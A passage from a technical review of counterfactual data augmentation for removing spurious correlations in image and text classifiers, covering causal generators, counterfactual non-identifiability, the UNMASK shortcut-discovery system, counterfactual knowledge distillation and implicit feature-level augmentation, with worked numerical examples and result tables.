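| Images added | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 6.2 points | 7.7 points | 6.7 points |
| Sampled | 5.5 points | 7.0 points | 5.2 points |

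Overall AUC was almost the same for all six, between 89.0 and 89.7. Deterministic conditioning needed no graph and avoided the problem as well as causal conditioning did. The argument for causal conditioning is that it combines the undirected version's accuracy when labels are scarce with the deterministic version's smaller age gap. The evidence for this comes from one disease, one generator design and a graph with three connected variables.

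### Two causal models that fit the same data

Even with the right graph, the data may not determine the right edit, as with the two rival models of lung volume. Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, use the smallest possible example, with one cause and one effect that each have two values. Let the cause be a disease and the effect a mark on the scan. Only four types of patient are possible, and two models can assume different proportions of them:

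| Type of patient | Mark when healthy? | Mark when ill? | Share in model A | Share in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark follows the disease | No | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| Mark does the opposite | Yes | No | 50% | 0% |
| Never has the mark | No | No | 0% | 50% |
| Always has the mark | Yes | Yes | 0% | 50% |

In both models, half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones have the mark. An experiment that gave or removed the disease at random would find the same proportions. The models differ in what they imply an ill patient's scan with the mark would show without the disease. Under model A, the patient must be of the first type, so the mark would disappear, while under model B the patient must be of the last type, so it would stay.

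The data provide two numbers, the share of marked scans among ill patients and the share among healthy ones. These cannot determine the four proportions, three of which can vary freely because the total must be 100%. Any mixture of models A and B fits equally well, and the probability that the mark disappears can be anything from 0 to 1. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes a family of such models, which give the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different counterfactuals. As with the lung models, this difference matters for augmentation mainly when training compares an image with its edit.

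Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, proved that the problem extends to images even when the causal graph is known. But they showed that a graph can narrow the possibilities. In their example, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair, and age affects hair colour. The goal is to find the probability that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old.

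If 20 of 100 people have grey hair when young and 40 have it when old, every model that fits the data and the graph gives a probability between 25% and 50% that a person who isn't grey when young would be grey when old. The probability is 25% if the first 20 all stay grey, because 20 of the other 80 must then turn grey. It is 50% if none of the first 20 would be grey when old, because all 40 must then come from the other 80. An editor that holds hair colour fixed gives 0%, which is outside this range. Without the graph, 0% would also be possible, since the correlation might not come from an effect of age.

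Further assumptions can settle the answer. For example, it is 25% if ageing never removes grey hair. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) proved a similar result for continuous outcomes in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*. A known graph and ordinary data are enough to determine the counterfactual outcome if there are no hidden common causes, the noise is a single number, and the outcome either always rises or always falls as the noise increases. They also proved that this result does not hold in general when the noise has several dimensions, as it does for an image whose pose, lighting and anatomy can all vary.

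Generators with reversible steps have the same problem. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) gives two reversible models that fit the same data but make different predictions about an intervention. One predicts that an outcome *y* would stay the same, and the other predicts that it would become −*y*. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose estimating how much counterfactuals could differ between models that fit the data equally well, so that users can decide whether the error is tolerable.

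### When holding the rest fixed is correct

Pan and Bareinboim also compared several generators on images of coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. A hidden common cause makes higher digits more likely to be red. A higher digit and the colour red each reduce the chance of a bar. They asked each generator to turn a red 3 with a bar into a 6. The data and the graph imply that the 6 should always be red and that the bar should disappear in at least 66% of cases.

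- A conditional autoencoder with no causal structure often changed the colour and usually kept the bar.
- The counterfactual generative network kept both the colour and the bar.
- DEAR, a causal generator that cannot represent hidden common causes, also failed to preserve the colour.
- Pan and Bareinboim's own generator, which used the full graph, kept the colour and removed the bar within the expected range.

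The next test was to remove the bar from a green 1. The bar affects nothing else, so the rest of the image should stay the same. On this test, the counterfactual generative network did as well as the generator with the full graph.

Swapping the background behind a cow usually doesn't require a causal graph, because the background has little effect on the animal. This may explain why hand-crafted edits do well without a graph on many image benchmarks. Changing a patient's age or diagnosis is more likely to require one, because the change can affect other variables in the patient's record.

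The comparison scored the generated images, not classifiers trained on them, and the most faithful edit may not be the best training example. A faithful generator preserves the association between digits and bars because the digit affects the bar. If that effect is absent where the classifier will be used, the bar is a shortcut, and a "wrong" edit that changes the digit but not the bar would do more to remove the classifier's reliance on it. The faithful edit preserves a useful clue when the effect is present everywhere, as with an effusion and small lungs.

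### Changing one attribute or all of them

Removing a spurious correlation may take less causal modelling than producing a faithful counterfactual. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) analyses images with one causal attribute, such as a digit's shape, and several non-causal ones, such as its colours. It assumes that hidden common causes link the attributes but that no attribute affects another. Changing one attribute while holding the others fixed is then always the causally correct edit.

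They measure confounding between two attributes *A* and *B* by how much observing one changes the probabilities of the other, compared with setting it by intervention. For one direction, this is the average of

log [*P*(*A* | *B*)/*P*(*A* | do(*B*))]

and the full measure adds the same quantity with *A* and *B* exchanged. Setting *B* has no effect on *A* in their graph, so *P*(*A* | do(*B*)) is simply *P*(*A*). The measure then equals twice the mutual information, a standard measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when two attributes are independent.

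Using natural logarithms, the measure is 0.74 for the 200 photographs with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. For the researchers' coloured digits, which have ten digits and ten colours, it rises from 0.07 when the colour is tied to the digit 10% of the time to 4.04 when it is tied 95% of the time.

The causal attribute becomes independent of the others if we randomly set it, all the non-causal attributes correlated with it, or both. CutMix, a common augmentation that mixes patches from different images, doesn't have this effect because every patch still shows the original combination of shape and colours. The counterfactual generative network sets every attribute, which Reddy and colleagues consider unnecessary. They set only the causal one, so they don't have to list the non-causal attributes or build a mechanism for each. Crowd workers use the same principle when they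 reverse the opinion in a film review and leave the rest unchanged.

But the proof applies to the generated images alone. If the originals stay in the training set, the edits have to flip every label to restore the balance, as with the word "romance" in film reviews. Choosing the animal at random for each existing background would only lower the measure for the 200 photographs from 0.74 to 0.16.

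The colours or textures matched the digit 95% of the time in training, and small digits were thin while large ones were thick. The last column is for predicting hair colour in CelebA portraits, where the researchers had strengthened the correlation between hair colour and gender.

| Training data | Attributes set | Coloured digits | Double-coloured digits | Textured digits | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
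| Originals | none | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% | 91.2% |
| Originals, repeating the exceptions | none | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% | 92.6% |
| Counterfactual generative network | all | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 72.9% |
| CycleGAN | non-causal | 68.8% | 46.3% | 34.7% | 90.5% |
| Conditional GAN | causal | 61.3% | 41.0% | 17.5% | 90.8% |
| Conditional diffusion model | causal | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% | 94.7% |

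The diffusion model's images gave the best results in every column. But a conditional GAN that set the same attribute did worse than no augmentation, so the quality of the generator mattered more than the choice of attribute. A fair test of the theory would use one generator for all three kinds of intervention.

The diffusion model also depended on exceptions to the correlation. The researchers trained their conditional generators on examples where the usual pairing did not hold, so such examples must exist and someone must identify them. Repeating those examples is therefore a better baseline than ordinary training, and the diffusion model beat that baseline by 2 to 17 points. In a second CelebA test, on recognising smiles, training on the exceptions alone gave 88.5%, slightly above the diffusion model's 87.4%.

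The counterfactual generative network's poor results call for some caution. The same digit scores appear in an earlier paper, *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), where ordinary training scored only 46.4%, 43.3% and 28.3%. The network beat that baseline on two of the three. It had also done far better in Sauer and Geiger's original tests, which did not vary the thickness of the digits. Reddy and colleagues found that it failed to capture the shape of very thin digits.

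### Labels, graphs, training time and image quality

Each extra piece of causal structure has a cost. The table compares what the main approaches require and how their images tend to fail.

| Approach | Labels | Causal knowledge | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic conditioning | Attributes of at least some images | Which attribute to change | Omits effects of the change |
| Undirected conditioning | The same | Which attributes are related | Also alters causes |
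| Causal conditioning | The same | The direction of every link | Repeats errors in the graph |
| Counterfactual generative network | Class only | Fixed split into shape, texture and background | Less realistic images, poor separation of parts |
| Changing one attribute with a CycleGAN | Class and correlated attribute, with exceptions | Which attribute to change | Needs a new model for each correlation |

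The 2022 method by Reddy and colleagues shows how few resources the last approach can require. To break a link between the colour red and the digit 7, it collects red 7s and red images of other digits, then trains a CycleGAN to turn the second group into the first. A CycleGAN learns to convert images between two collections without matched pairs. Given a green 9, the trained network should produce a green 7. Two additional networks penalise the CycleGAN during training if it fails to change the digit or if it changes the colour.

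Training took 1 to 3 minutes on the digit datasets, compared with 103 to 111 minutes for the counterfactual generative network. These times are for changing one attribute, so the gap would shrink with many correlated attributes. Accuracy was also higher, at 65.6%, 92.4% and 77.7% on the three digit datasets. Part of that gain may come from an extra penalty that encouraged the classifier to give similar outputs for images of the same class.

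For tables of numbers, the generator can be much simpler. Mohebbi, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression*, train an ordinary model to predict an outcome and treat its error on each example as the noise, so abduction takes a single subtraction. If the model predicts a price of $400,000 for a house that sold for $430,000 after a bidding war, the noise is $30,000. If a better garage raises the prediction to $405,000, the same $30,000 is added and the new example gets a price of $435,000.

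This works only if the garage is unrelated to whatever caused the error. If a hidden factor, such as the owner's wealth, influences both the garage and the price, the $30,000 would change too. The program therefore does not change any feature that appears related to the errors, and it discards all the new examples if they do not significantly improve predictions in cross-validation. The method reduced the average squared error by 22.9% for a small neural network and 6.4% for XGBoost, a decision-tree method. However, it is meant for small datasets, and its final check uses held-out examples from the same data, where a spurious correlation would still improve predictions.

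## Finding the non-causal attributes to edit

Editing a non-causal attribute requires knowing that it exists and that it is non-causal. For example, if most cows in a training set are brown and most camels are pale, coat colour is a shortcut.

Every approach needs someone with this knowledge, but who that is varies. In hand-crafted augmentation, an editor has to notice coat colour and change it in some of the images. In a causal generative model, whoever draws the graph has to include coat colour as a separate variable. With a general-purpose image model, the user has to mention coat colour in the prompt or hope that the model varies it anyway. Label-flipping edits don't require a list of shortcuts, but they do require someone to know what makes the label correct, because an editor who turns a brown cow into a pale camel preserves the shortcut.

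Training methods that use no edits also need causal knowledge. Feder and colleagues describe methods that penalise a classifier when its predictions depend on an attribute such as the hospital a medical record came from. The right penalty depends on the causal direction between text and label. A patient's diagnosis influences what the doctor writes, so predictions should be unrelated to the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. In content moderation, the text determines the label, so predictions should be unrelated to the attribute overall.

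The wrong penalty can penalize a perfect classifier. If 80% of the patients at one hospital have the condition and 20% at another, a perfect classifier would predict it four times as often at the first, and the content moderation penalty would penalize that difference. The records don't contain the information needed to tell which penalty applies.

### Why unlabelled data cannot supply the answer

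Automatically splitting images into their separate attributes without labels, known as unsupervised disentanglement, would save a lot of work. In 2018, Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any model that separates two or more independent, continuous attributes, there is another that fits the data equally well but mixes them all together.

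A small example shows why. Take images that differ only in the brightness of the animal, *a*, and the brightness of the background, *b*. Both vary independently, following the same bell curve around an average of zero. Now define two new quantities:

*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2

*v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2

These also vary independently and follow the same bell curve, so a generator controlled by *u* and *v* can produce the same images, in the same proportions, as one controlled by *a* and *b*. More unlabelled images would not help choose between them.

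However, the two generators make different edits. An image with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 has *u* = 1.41 and *v* = 0. Setting *b* to zero darkens only the background, while setting *u* to zero also darkens the animal, so it does not produce "the same cow on a darker background".

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, ran into this problem with pictures of a small square on a plain background. The pictures varied in the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. A standard decomposition without labels found the two kinds of brightness but mixed horizontal and vertical position together. Bender and Morik point out that two diagonal directions describe the square's position just as well as horizontal and vertical ones.

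Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, and found no reliable way to tell without labels which ones separated the attributes well. Extra assumptions can help. For example, the counterfactual generative network can separate an object from its background because its designers fixed in advance how the two combine. But a strong spurious correlation in the training set makes separation harder, because the attributes nearly always change together.

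Even a perfect separation of attributes would leave the problem of identifying which ones are causal. For example, a program could find "hump" and "sand" as separate attributes without identifying which of them makes an animal a camel.

### Habitats and spelling

People can also disagree about which attributes to edit. For example, a classifier might distinguish two similar bird species, one living mostly in marshes and the other mostly in meadows. Habitat is non-causal, because moving a bird to a different habitat doesn't change its species. But habitat is still evidence of the species, because species influences where a bird lives.

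Suppose the bird's shape identifies the species in 80% of photographs and is too blurred to help in the other 20%. The habitat indicates the right species 90% of the time. A classifier that uses the habitat only when the shape is unclear gets 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 98% right. A classifier trained on swapped backgrounds learns to ignore habitat, so it has to guess when the shape is blurred and gets 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 90% right.

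If both classifiers are used in a region where the habitats are reversed, so that the background indicates the right species only 10% of the time, the one that uses habitat falls to 82% accuracy while the other stays at 90%. Whether to edit the background therefore depends on where people will use the classifier, as well as on what causes what. Someone who sorts photographs from a single nature reserve may be better off not editing the habitat.

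Feder and colleagues ask whether "congress" should become "parliament" in a British version of an American text. This case is harder because it is unclear what the edited text should look like. They point out that the answer depends on whether a writer's country affects the subject of the text or only its spelling.

Whether an attribute is safe to edit also depends on the label. Suppose a classifier is trained mostly on American letters to pick out those about politics. Changing "congress" to "parliament" keeps the label correct and prepares the classifier for British letters. But if the label is "about the United States", the same change makes it wrong. An editor told only to "change the dialect and keep everything else the same" could not tell whether to make the change in either case.

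### Choosing edits that hide where the data came from

One way to avoid naming the non-causal attributes is to use data from several sources, or domains, such as different hospitals. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, start with a list of possible transformations, such as rotations and colour changes. With each one, they transform the training images and train a network to recognise which domain an image came from. They choose the transformation that makes the network least accurate.

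Suppose images come from three hospitals whose scanners produce slightly different tints. The network might still identify the hospital 95% of the time after random rotations, but only 40% of the time after random colour changes, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The method would therefore choose the colour changes. Randomising the colours acts like an intervention on an attribute that the hospital influences, so a classifier can no longer use the tint to infer the hospital and, from that, the diagnosis.

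The test doesn't require anyone to know in advance that the scanners differ in tint, but someone still has to make sure that every transformation on the list preserves the label. Painting every image black, for example, would hide the hospital perfectly but also remove all signs of disease. If one hospital treats sicker patients, signs of disease also reveal the hospital, so the test may favour a transformation that hides them. The test also cannot find a shortcut that is equally common in every domain, because such a shortcut doesn't help to identify the domain.

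### Ranking phrases by their association with a label

Shortcuts in text are often words or short phrases, which a program can count. Christopher Román Jaimes, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, scores every two-word phrase *w* in SNLI's hypotheses for each label *l*:

score = log(number of times *w* appears with *l*) × log[*P*(*l* | *w*)/*P*(*l*)]

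The second factor is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual. The first factor gives common phrases more weight, but the logarithm limits its effect. An older version of the score uses the count without the logarithm, which puts "in the" at the top of the list for contradiction. That phrase appears 33,127 times, and 42% of those hypotheses are contradictions, only slightly above the one third expected by chance. "Nobody is" appears 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. The older score is 3,269 for "in the" and 1,962 for "nobody is". With the logarithm, the scores are about 2 and 8.

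The phrases "is sleeping", "at home" and "a cat" also rank near the top for contradiction. "A human" and "is outside" predict entailment, and "tall human" predicts neutral. These phrases reflect how crowd workers wrote the dataset from photo captions. Workers could easily write a true sentence by replacing "a dog in a field" with "an animal is outside", or a false one by starting with "nobody is".

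The score alone cannot show whether a phrase is a shortcut or a cause. In film reviews, "terrible" would rank highly for the negative label, but it is a legitimate reason for that label. The score works for inference because people already know that the label describes how two sentences are related, so no phrase in the hypothesis should be enough to predict it.

Jaimes relied on the same fact in the edits described earlier, which change only the premise. For example, for the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the language model edited a premise about boys on a trampoline to put the trampoline indoors. The same hypothesis then appears with two labels. A network given only the hypotheses scored 61.6% on SNLI, but it never classified both the original and the edited example in a pair correctly, because it has to give the same answer to each.

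Training on the edits raised a full classifier's accuracy on the pairs from 63.5% to 81.0%, but the edits covered only the 20 highest-ranked phrases. A list of two-word phrases also cannot represent shortcuts such as the length of the hypothesis or the number of words it shares with the premise.

### Testing patterns that a language model proposes

*UNMASK*, a system from August 2026, can find these more complicated shortcuts because it represents each one as a short piece of code. It also tests whether a particular classifier uses the shortcut, since a classifier may ignore a pattern that is common in its training data. The main experiment used 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI and went through six steps:

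1. *Propose.* OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five superficial patterns per batch. For each one, it writes a line of code that returns true or false, such as a test for whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. This produced 625 patterns.
2. *Check the code.* The program runs each test on the examples that inspired it. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the results match the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty tests. After the program had removed faulty tests and near-duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
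3. *Filter.* The program looks for associations between patterns and labels in 70% of the data, then checks whether they also hold in the other 30%. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 possible associations, so an ordinary 5% threshold would let through about 26 by chance. The program therefore uses a stricter threshold. It keeps the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.
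4. *Screen the classifier.* The program finds examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it predicts. If the classifier chooses the predicted label unusually often for these examples, the pattern goes on to the next step.
5. *Edit.* GPT-4o removes the pattern and tries to keep the correct label the same. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. GPT-4o gets several attempts.
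6. *Measure.* If the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the change is statistically significant, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

The whole process cost less than $10 in language model fees. The researchers tested it on BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established some of the shortcuts each model uses. UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows a selection.

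| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability after removal | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT |
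| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without a pattern. When the hypothesis contains a negation word, 53% of pairs are contradictions, which is odds of about 1.1 to 1. Without a negation word, about 28% are contradictions, which is odds of about 0.4 to 1. The ratio is 2.86. The paper's introduction gives this ratio for the word "never", but its tables show that the ratio is for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never".

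The pattern in the last row has the highest odds ratio but failed the final test. The researchers conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a classifier uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because BERT may well use the pattern. Removing it changed BERT's probability almost as much as removing negation words did. But the pattern is rare, so the test had only 27 edited examples, and the researchers estimate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

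### Repair by reweighting

The researchers use UNMASK's edited texts for testing rather than training, partly because Joshi and He found that the benefits of such edits depend on the type of change. For training, the researchers use the code to sort existing examples into groups by pattern and label, and change how much each group counts.

The most successful version for natural language inference also trains a small model that sees only the patterns. Training combines this model's predictions with BERT's, so learning what the patterns already explain does little to improve the combined predictions. BERT's accuracy on HANS, where sentence pairs share many words but often differ in meaning, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa's rose by 4.1 points from 74.5%. BERT still got most of the difficult HANS pairs wrong in two of the three categories.

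On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the researchers retrained only BERT's last layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used human labels for the groups. Six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained words for religions, races or sexual orientations, although UNMASK had no access to the dataset's identity labels.

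Simple word counts did not find these groups. The ten words most strongly associated with a label were all insults, and grouping the comments by them gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%. Applying UNMASK's statistical filter to the words raised this to 68.2%. The language model therefore seems to suggest patterns that counting misses, probably because it has learned from other text which groups people tend to insult. But the ranking depended on the repair method. With the combined training that worked best for inference, the insults did better than UNMASK's patterns (69.3% against 66.0%).

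### When the pattern is part of the task

UNMASK prompts GPT-4o for patterns that are not essential to the task, so it relies on GPT-4o's judgement of what is causal. That judgement is not always convincing. For toxic comments, one of the patterns was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the insults lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest drop for any pattern, although the edits often removed several patterns at once. By UNMASK's criteria, insults are therefore the clearest shortcut, but they are often what makes a comment toxic.

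For film reviews, by contrast, UNMASK confirmed none of the patterns it tested. The statistical filter had selected ten patterns from each of two datasets, nearly all of them lists of opinion words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Five patterns in one dataset and eight in the other had enough examples to test, and the average change in BERT's probability was less than 1 point. The researchers consider this result correct, because opinion words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

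But insults are related to toxicity in much the same way, and they produced the opposite result. The test measures whether the classifier still recognises the label when the text expresses it in another way, not whether the attribute is causal. BERT recognises many other ways a review can be negative without "terrible", but it apparently misses many toxic comments that contain no insults. This is useful to know, but the right response may be to add more examples of polite hostility, not to teach the classifier that insults are irrelevant.

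Treating a causal attribute as a shortcut can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. When the researchers tried to remove the opinion-word patterns despite the negative result for film reviews, most methods hardly changed BERT's accuracy, but one that erases the corresponding information from the network's internal representation reduced it from 92.1% to 72.2%.

The same question arises for reward models. On questions about safety, UNMASK found that people almost always preferred answers that refused to give out personal information, with an odds ratio of 161. The paper lists this among the spurious features, but refusing may be what made those answers better. Another pattern, a preference for answers that name a house from *Harry Potter*, is more obviously an accident of the questions in the dataset. A person can easily tell these two cases apart, but not from the statistics alone.

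UNMASK also cannot find shortcuts that are too complex to express in a simple line of code, such as topic or writing style. This includes most shortcuts in images. For example, no short rule on pixels can detect grass.

### Asking a teacher about each generated image

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced an alternative for images, mentioned earlier, called counterfactual knowledge distillation. A generator alters a picture of a cow until the classifier labels it "camel". If a teacher finds that only the ground has changed, the program adds the altered picture to the training set as a "cow". The "Clever Hans predictors" of the title are classifiers that rely on shortcuts, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

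The teacher doesn't have to list the shortcuts in advance, only to recognise one when the generator produces it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe three kinds of teacher:

- *A person* compares the pictures on a screen. This needs knowledge of the subject but not of machine learning, though it becomes impractical for thousands of images.
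- *An oracle* is another classifier, trained on data without the spurious correlation.
- *An analyser* is a program that checks whether the change falls inside a region that someone has marked as relevant.

Generating the images used to be slow, because the program had to adjust each one in many small steps. Disentangled diffusion autoencoders, which Bender and Morik introduced in January 2026 and a larger team extended in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, are much faster. A large pretrained model converts the picture into a list of numbers, *z*. A dictionary then describes *z* as a combination of directions, each of which ideally represents one attribute. To change an attribute, the program replaces its value *c* with a new value *c′*:

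*z′* = *z* + (*c′* − *c*) × *v*

where *v* is the direction. The new value is the highest or lowest that occurs in a set of real images, which keeps the edit within a realistic range. A diffusion model then turns *z′* back into a picture, using the noise recovered from the original to preserve the other details. On portraits, this produced about 14 images per second, compared with 0.02 for the most accurate of the older methods.

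The dictionary can come from labelled attributes or from a decomposition without labels. Locatello and colleagues' result still applies to the decomposition, so a direction may mix several attributes, though the teacher sees the mixture before it enters the training set.

### Results with a reliable teacher

The researchers measured average group accuracy, the mean accuracy over all combinations of label and shortcut, and reported how much of the remaining error each method removed:

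gain = (new accuracy − old accuracy)/(100% − old accuracy)

For example, accuracy in telling crocodiles from lizards rose from 57% to 64%. The classifier improved by 7 of a possible 43 points, so the gain is 16%. The table gives the results for four tasks.

| Task | Shortcut | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 77.0% |
| Blond hair in portraits | Gender | 35.5% |
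| Tumour in a tissue sample | Hospital | 35.0% |
| Crocodile or lizard | Surroundings | 16.3% |

The results for tissue samples varied considerably between training runs. The earlier version of the method, which Bender and Morik tested only on the first two tasks, did slightly better than the later one on squares but much worse on blond hair. It raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9% for squares, which is 83% of the possible improvement, and from 74.3% to 78.3% for blond hair, which is 16%. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups, a much simpler method, reached 77.5% for blond hair, less than a point lower. But it needs group labels and barely helped with squares (52.1%).

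The tissue samples are a particularly difficult test because the hospital predicted the label perfectly in the training data. When Ibrahim and colleagues made sex a perfect predictor of disease in chest X-rays, generated images hardly helped. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the better result on the tissue samples is that the method used outside information. The pretrained model had learned from other tissue images, and the teacher was an oracle trained on data without the correlation.

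All four tasks in the table used an oracle classifier in place of a human expert, though anyone who already had such a classifier could simply use it. The oracle makes the experiments repeatable, but the results don't show how well real experts would do.

In one experiment with a human teacher, the researchers examined a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs. They took an existing dictionary of 6,144 directions and ranked them by how often an edit changed the classifier's prediction. The program checked each edited picture with the real classifier and confirmed that the intended attribute had changed. The top-ranked directions included graffiti, a shortcut other researchers had already found, and railway tracks, a new one. The first author marked the tracks as a shortcut, and one round of retraining raised average group accuracy from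 96.4% to 97.2%.

The pictures were more informative than the names that software had assigned to the directions. The direction named "bin" changed the body of the carriage, which is a causal attribute, but a teacher who saw only the name might have listed it as a shortcut. The direction named "tracks" produced a view along the rails, often with no train, and the classifier labeled this empty track a freight car.

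### When the teacher makes a mistake

If a teacher doesn't notice that an edit has turned the cow into a camel, a picture of a camel enters the training set with the label "cow", and the classifier learns to ignore the animal's shape. If the teacher thinks the animal has changed when only the ground has, the program discards a useful picture and the shortcut remains.

Missing a real shortcut therefore does less harm than flagging a false one, at least when the program discards the images that the teacher accepts. In Bender and colleagues' written description of the method, though not in their pseudocode, the program also adds accepted images to the training set with the new label. A cow on sand could then enter the training set as a "camel", which would strengthen the shortcut.

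If the teacher makes mistakes at a fixed rate, they do more damage as the classifier improves. Suppose the generator makes 800 pictures, 600 of which change only the shortcut, and the teacher misjudges 10% of each kind. The program adds 540 correctly labelled pictures and 20 mislabelled ones, so less than 4% of the new labels are wrong. After some retraining, the classifier relies less on the shortcut, and perhaps only 200 of the next 800 pictures change the shortcut alone. The program now adds 180 correctly labelled pictures and 60 mislabelled ones, so a quarter of the new labels are wrong.

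None of these studies reports what happens when the teacher makes errors at a known rate. The closest experiment compares a teacher who judges every picture with a less precise one, who judges a whole direction at once from a collage of examples and so makes far fewer decisions. For the squares, the less precise teacher worked as well (a gain of 80.1%, against 79.2% when judging every picture). For blond hair, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%. The researchers explain that the directions for faces are less cleanly separated, so one decision accepts or rejects good and bad pictures together.

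The teacher's mistakes also affect the decision to stop. Validation accuracy is a poor guide, because the validation images usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training images. Bender and colleagues instead use *feedback accuracy*, the share of generated changes that the teacher accepts as real changes to the causal attribute. A high share should mean that the classifier now relies on that attribute. But a teacher who also recognises camels by the sand would accept every cow moved to the desert as a change into a camel, and feedback accuracy could reach 100% while the classifier still relied on the background.

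## Augmenting a network's internal features instead of its inputs

A neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer predicts the label from that list. Editing an image affects the prediction only by changing these features, so a program could change them directly without producing an edited image.

Zhou, Wu and Ng prefer augmenting internal features to hand-crafted edits and causal generative models because it requires no list of non-causal attributes and no extra samples. Their method, implicit counterfactual data augmentation (ICDA), shifts each example's features towards other classes. *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou and Wu, 2023), another version of the same work, gives the derivation and results.

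### Implicit semantic data augmentation

ICDA builds on *Implicit Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Networks* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a method for improving accuracy in general. The earlier method relies on the fact that moving an image's features in certain directions corresponds to a meaningful change, such as adding glasses to a face. Finding these directions usually takes many human labels, and random directions may be meaningless for a given class, as adding glasses would be for cars.

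Wang and colleagues therefore take the directions from the variation within each class. During training, the program keeps a running estimate of each class's covariance matrix *V*, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If some people in the training set wear glasses, the features for "person" vary in the direction of glasses but hardly at all in the direction of propellers, which only planes have.

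To augment an example with features *h* and label *y*, the program keeps the label and draws new features from a normal distribution with mean *h* and covariance *λV*(*y*). The strength *λ* starts at zero and grows during training because the early covariance estimates are poor.

### From infinitely many copies to a loss

Drawing many copies of every example would be slow, but a formula can replace them. Suppose the only classes are "dog" and "wolf", and let *d* be the wolf score minus the dog score. The usual training loss for a picture of a dog is log(1 + *e*ᵈ). If *d* is −2, the loss is 0.127.

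Now suppose the random shifts make *d* vary around −2 with a variance of 1. The average loss over infinitely many copies is about 0.183, but no simple formula gives this number. The average of *e*ᵈ does have a simple formula, and here it equals *e* to the power of −2 + ½, or *e*⁻¹·⁵. Using that average inside the logarithm gives log(1 + *e*⁻¹·⁵) = 0.201. Averaging before taking the logarithm never gives a lower result than averaging afterwards, so 0.201 is an upper bound on the average loss, and training can minimise this bound instead.

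The whole infinite set of copies thus reduces to adding half the variance to the score of each wrong class. With *w*(*c*) for the last layer's weights for class *c*, and Δ(*c*) for *w*(*c*) − *w*(*y*), the added amount is

(*λ*/2) × Δ(*c*)ᵀ*V*(*y*)Δ(*c*)

The network must then score the correct class higher above another class when the correct class's features vary a lot in the direction that separates the two. On ImageNet, this reduced ResNet-50's error rate from 23.0% to 21.9% and lengthened training by 7.6%.

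This is a poor remedy for spurious correlations, because it depends on variation within a class. If the background is coded as 1 for grass and 0 for sand, its variance among cows is 0.25 when half of them stand on grass, 0.09 when 90% do, and zero when all do. The penalty for relying on the background therefore shrinks as the correlation gets stronger. Zhou and Wu agree that earlier implicit methods do not overcome spurious correlations.

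### Shifting an example towards another class

ICDA also uses information about the other classes. For an example of class *y* and another class *c*, it draws the shift from a bell curve with

mean *α*(*c*)*μ*(*c*) and covariance *V*(*y*) + *α*(*c*)*V*(*c*)

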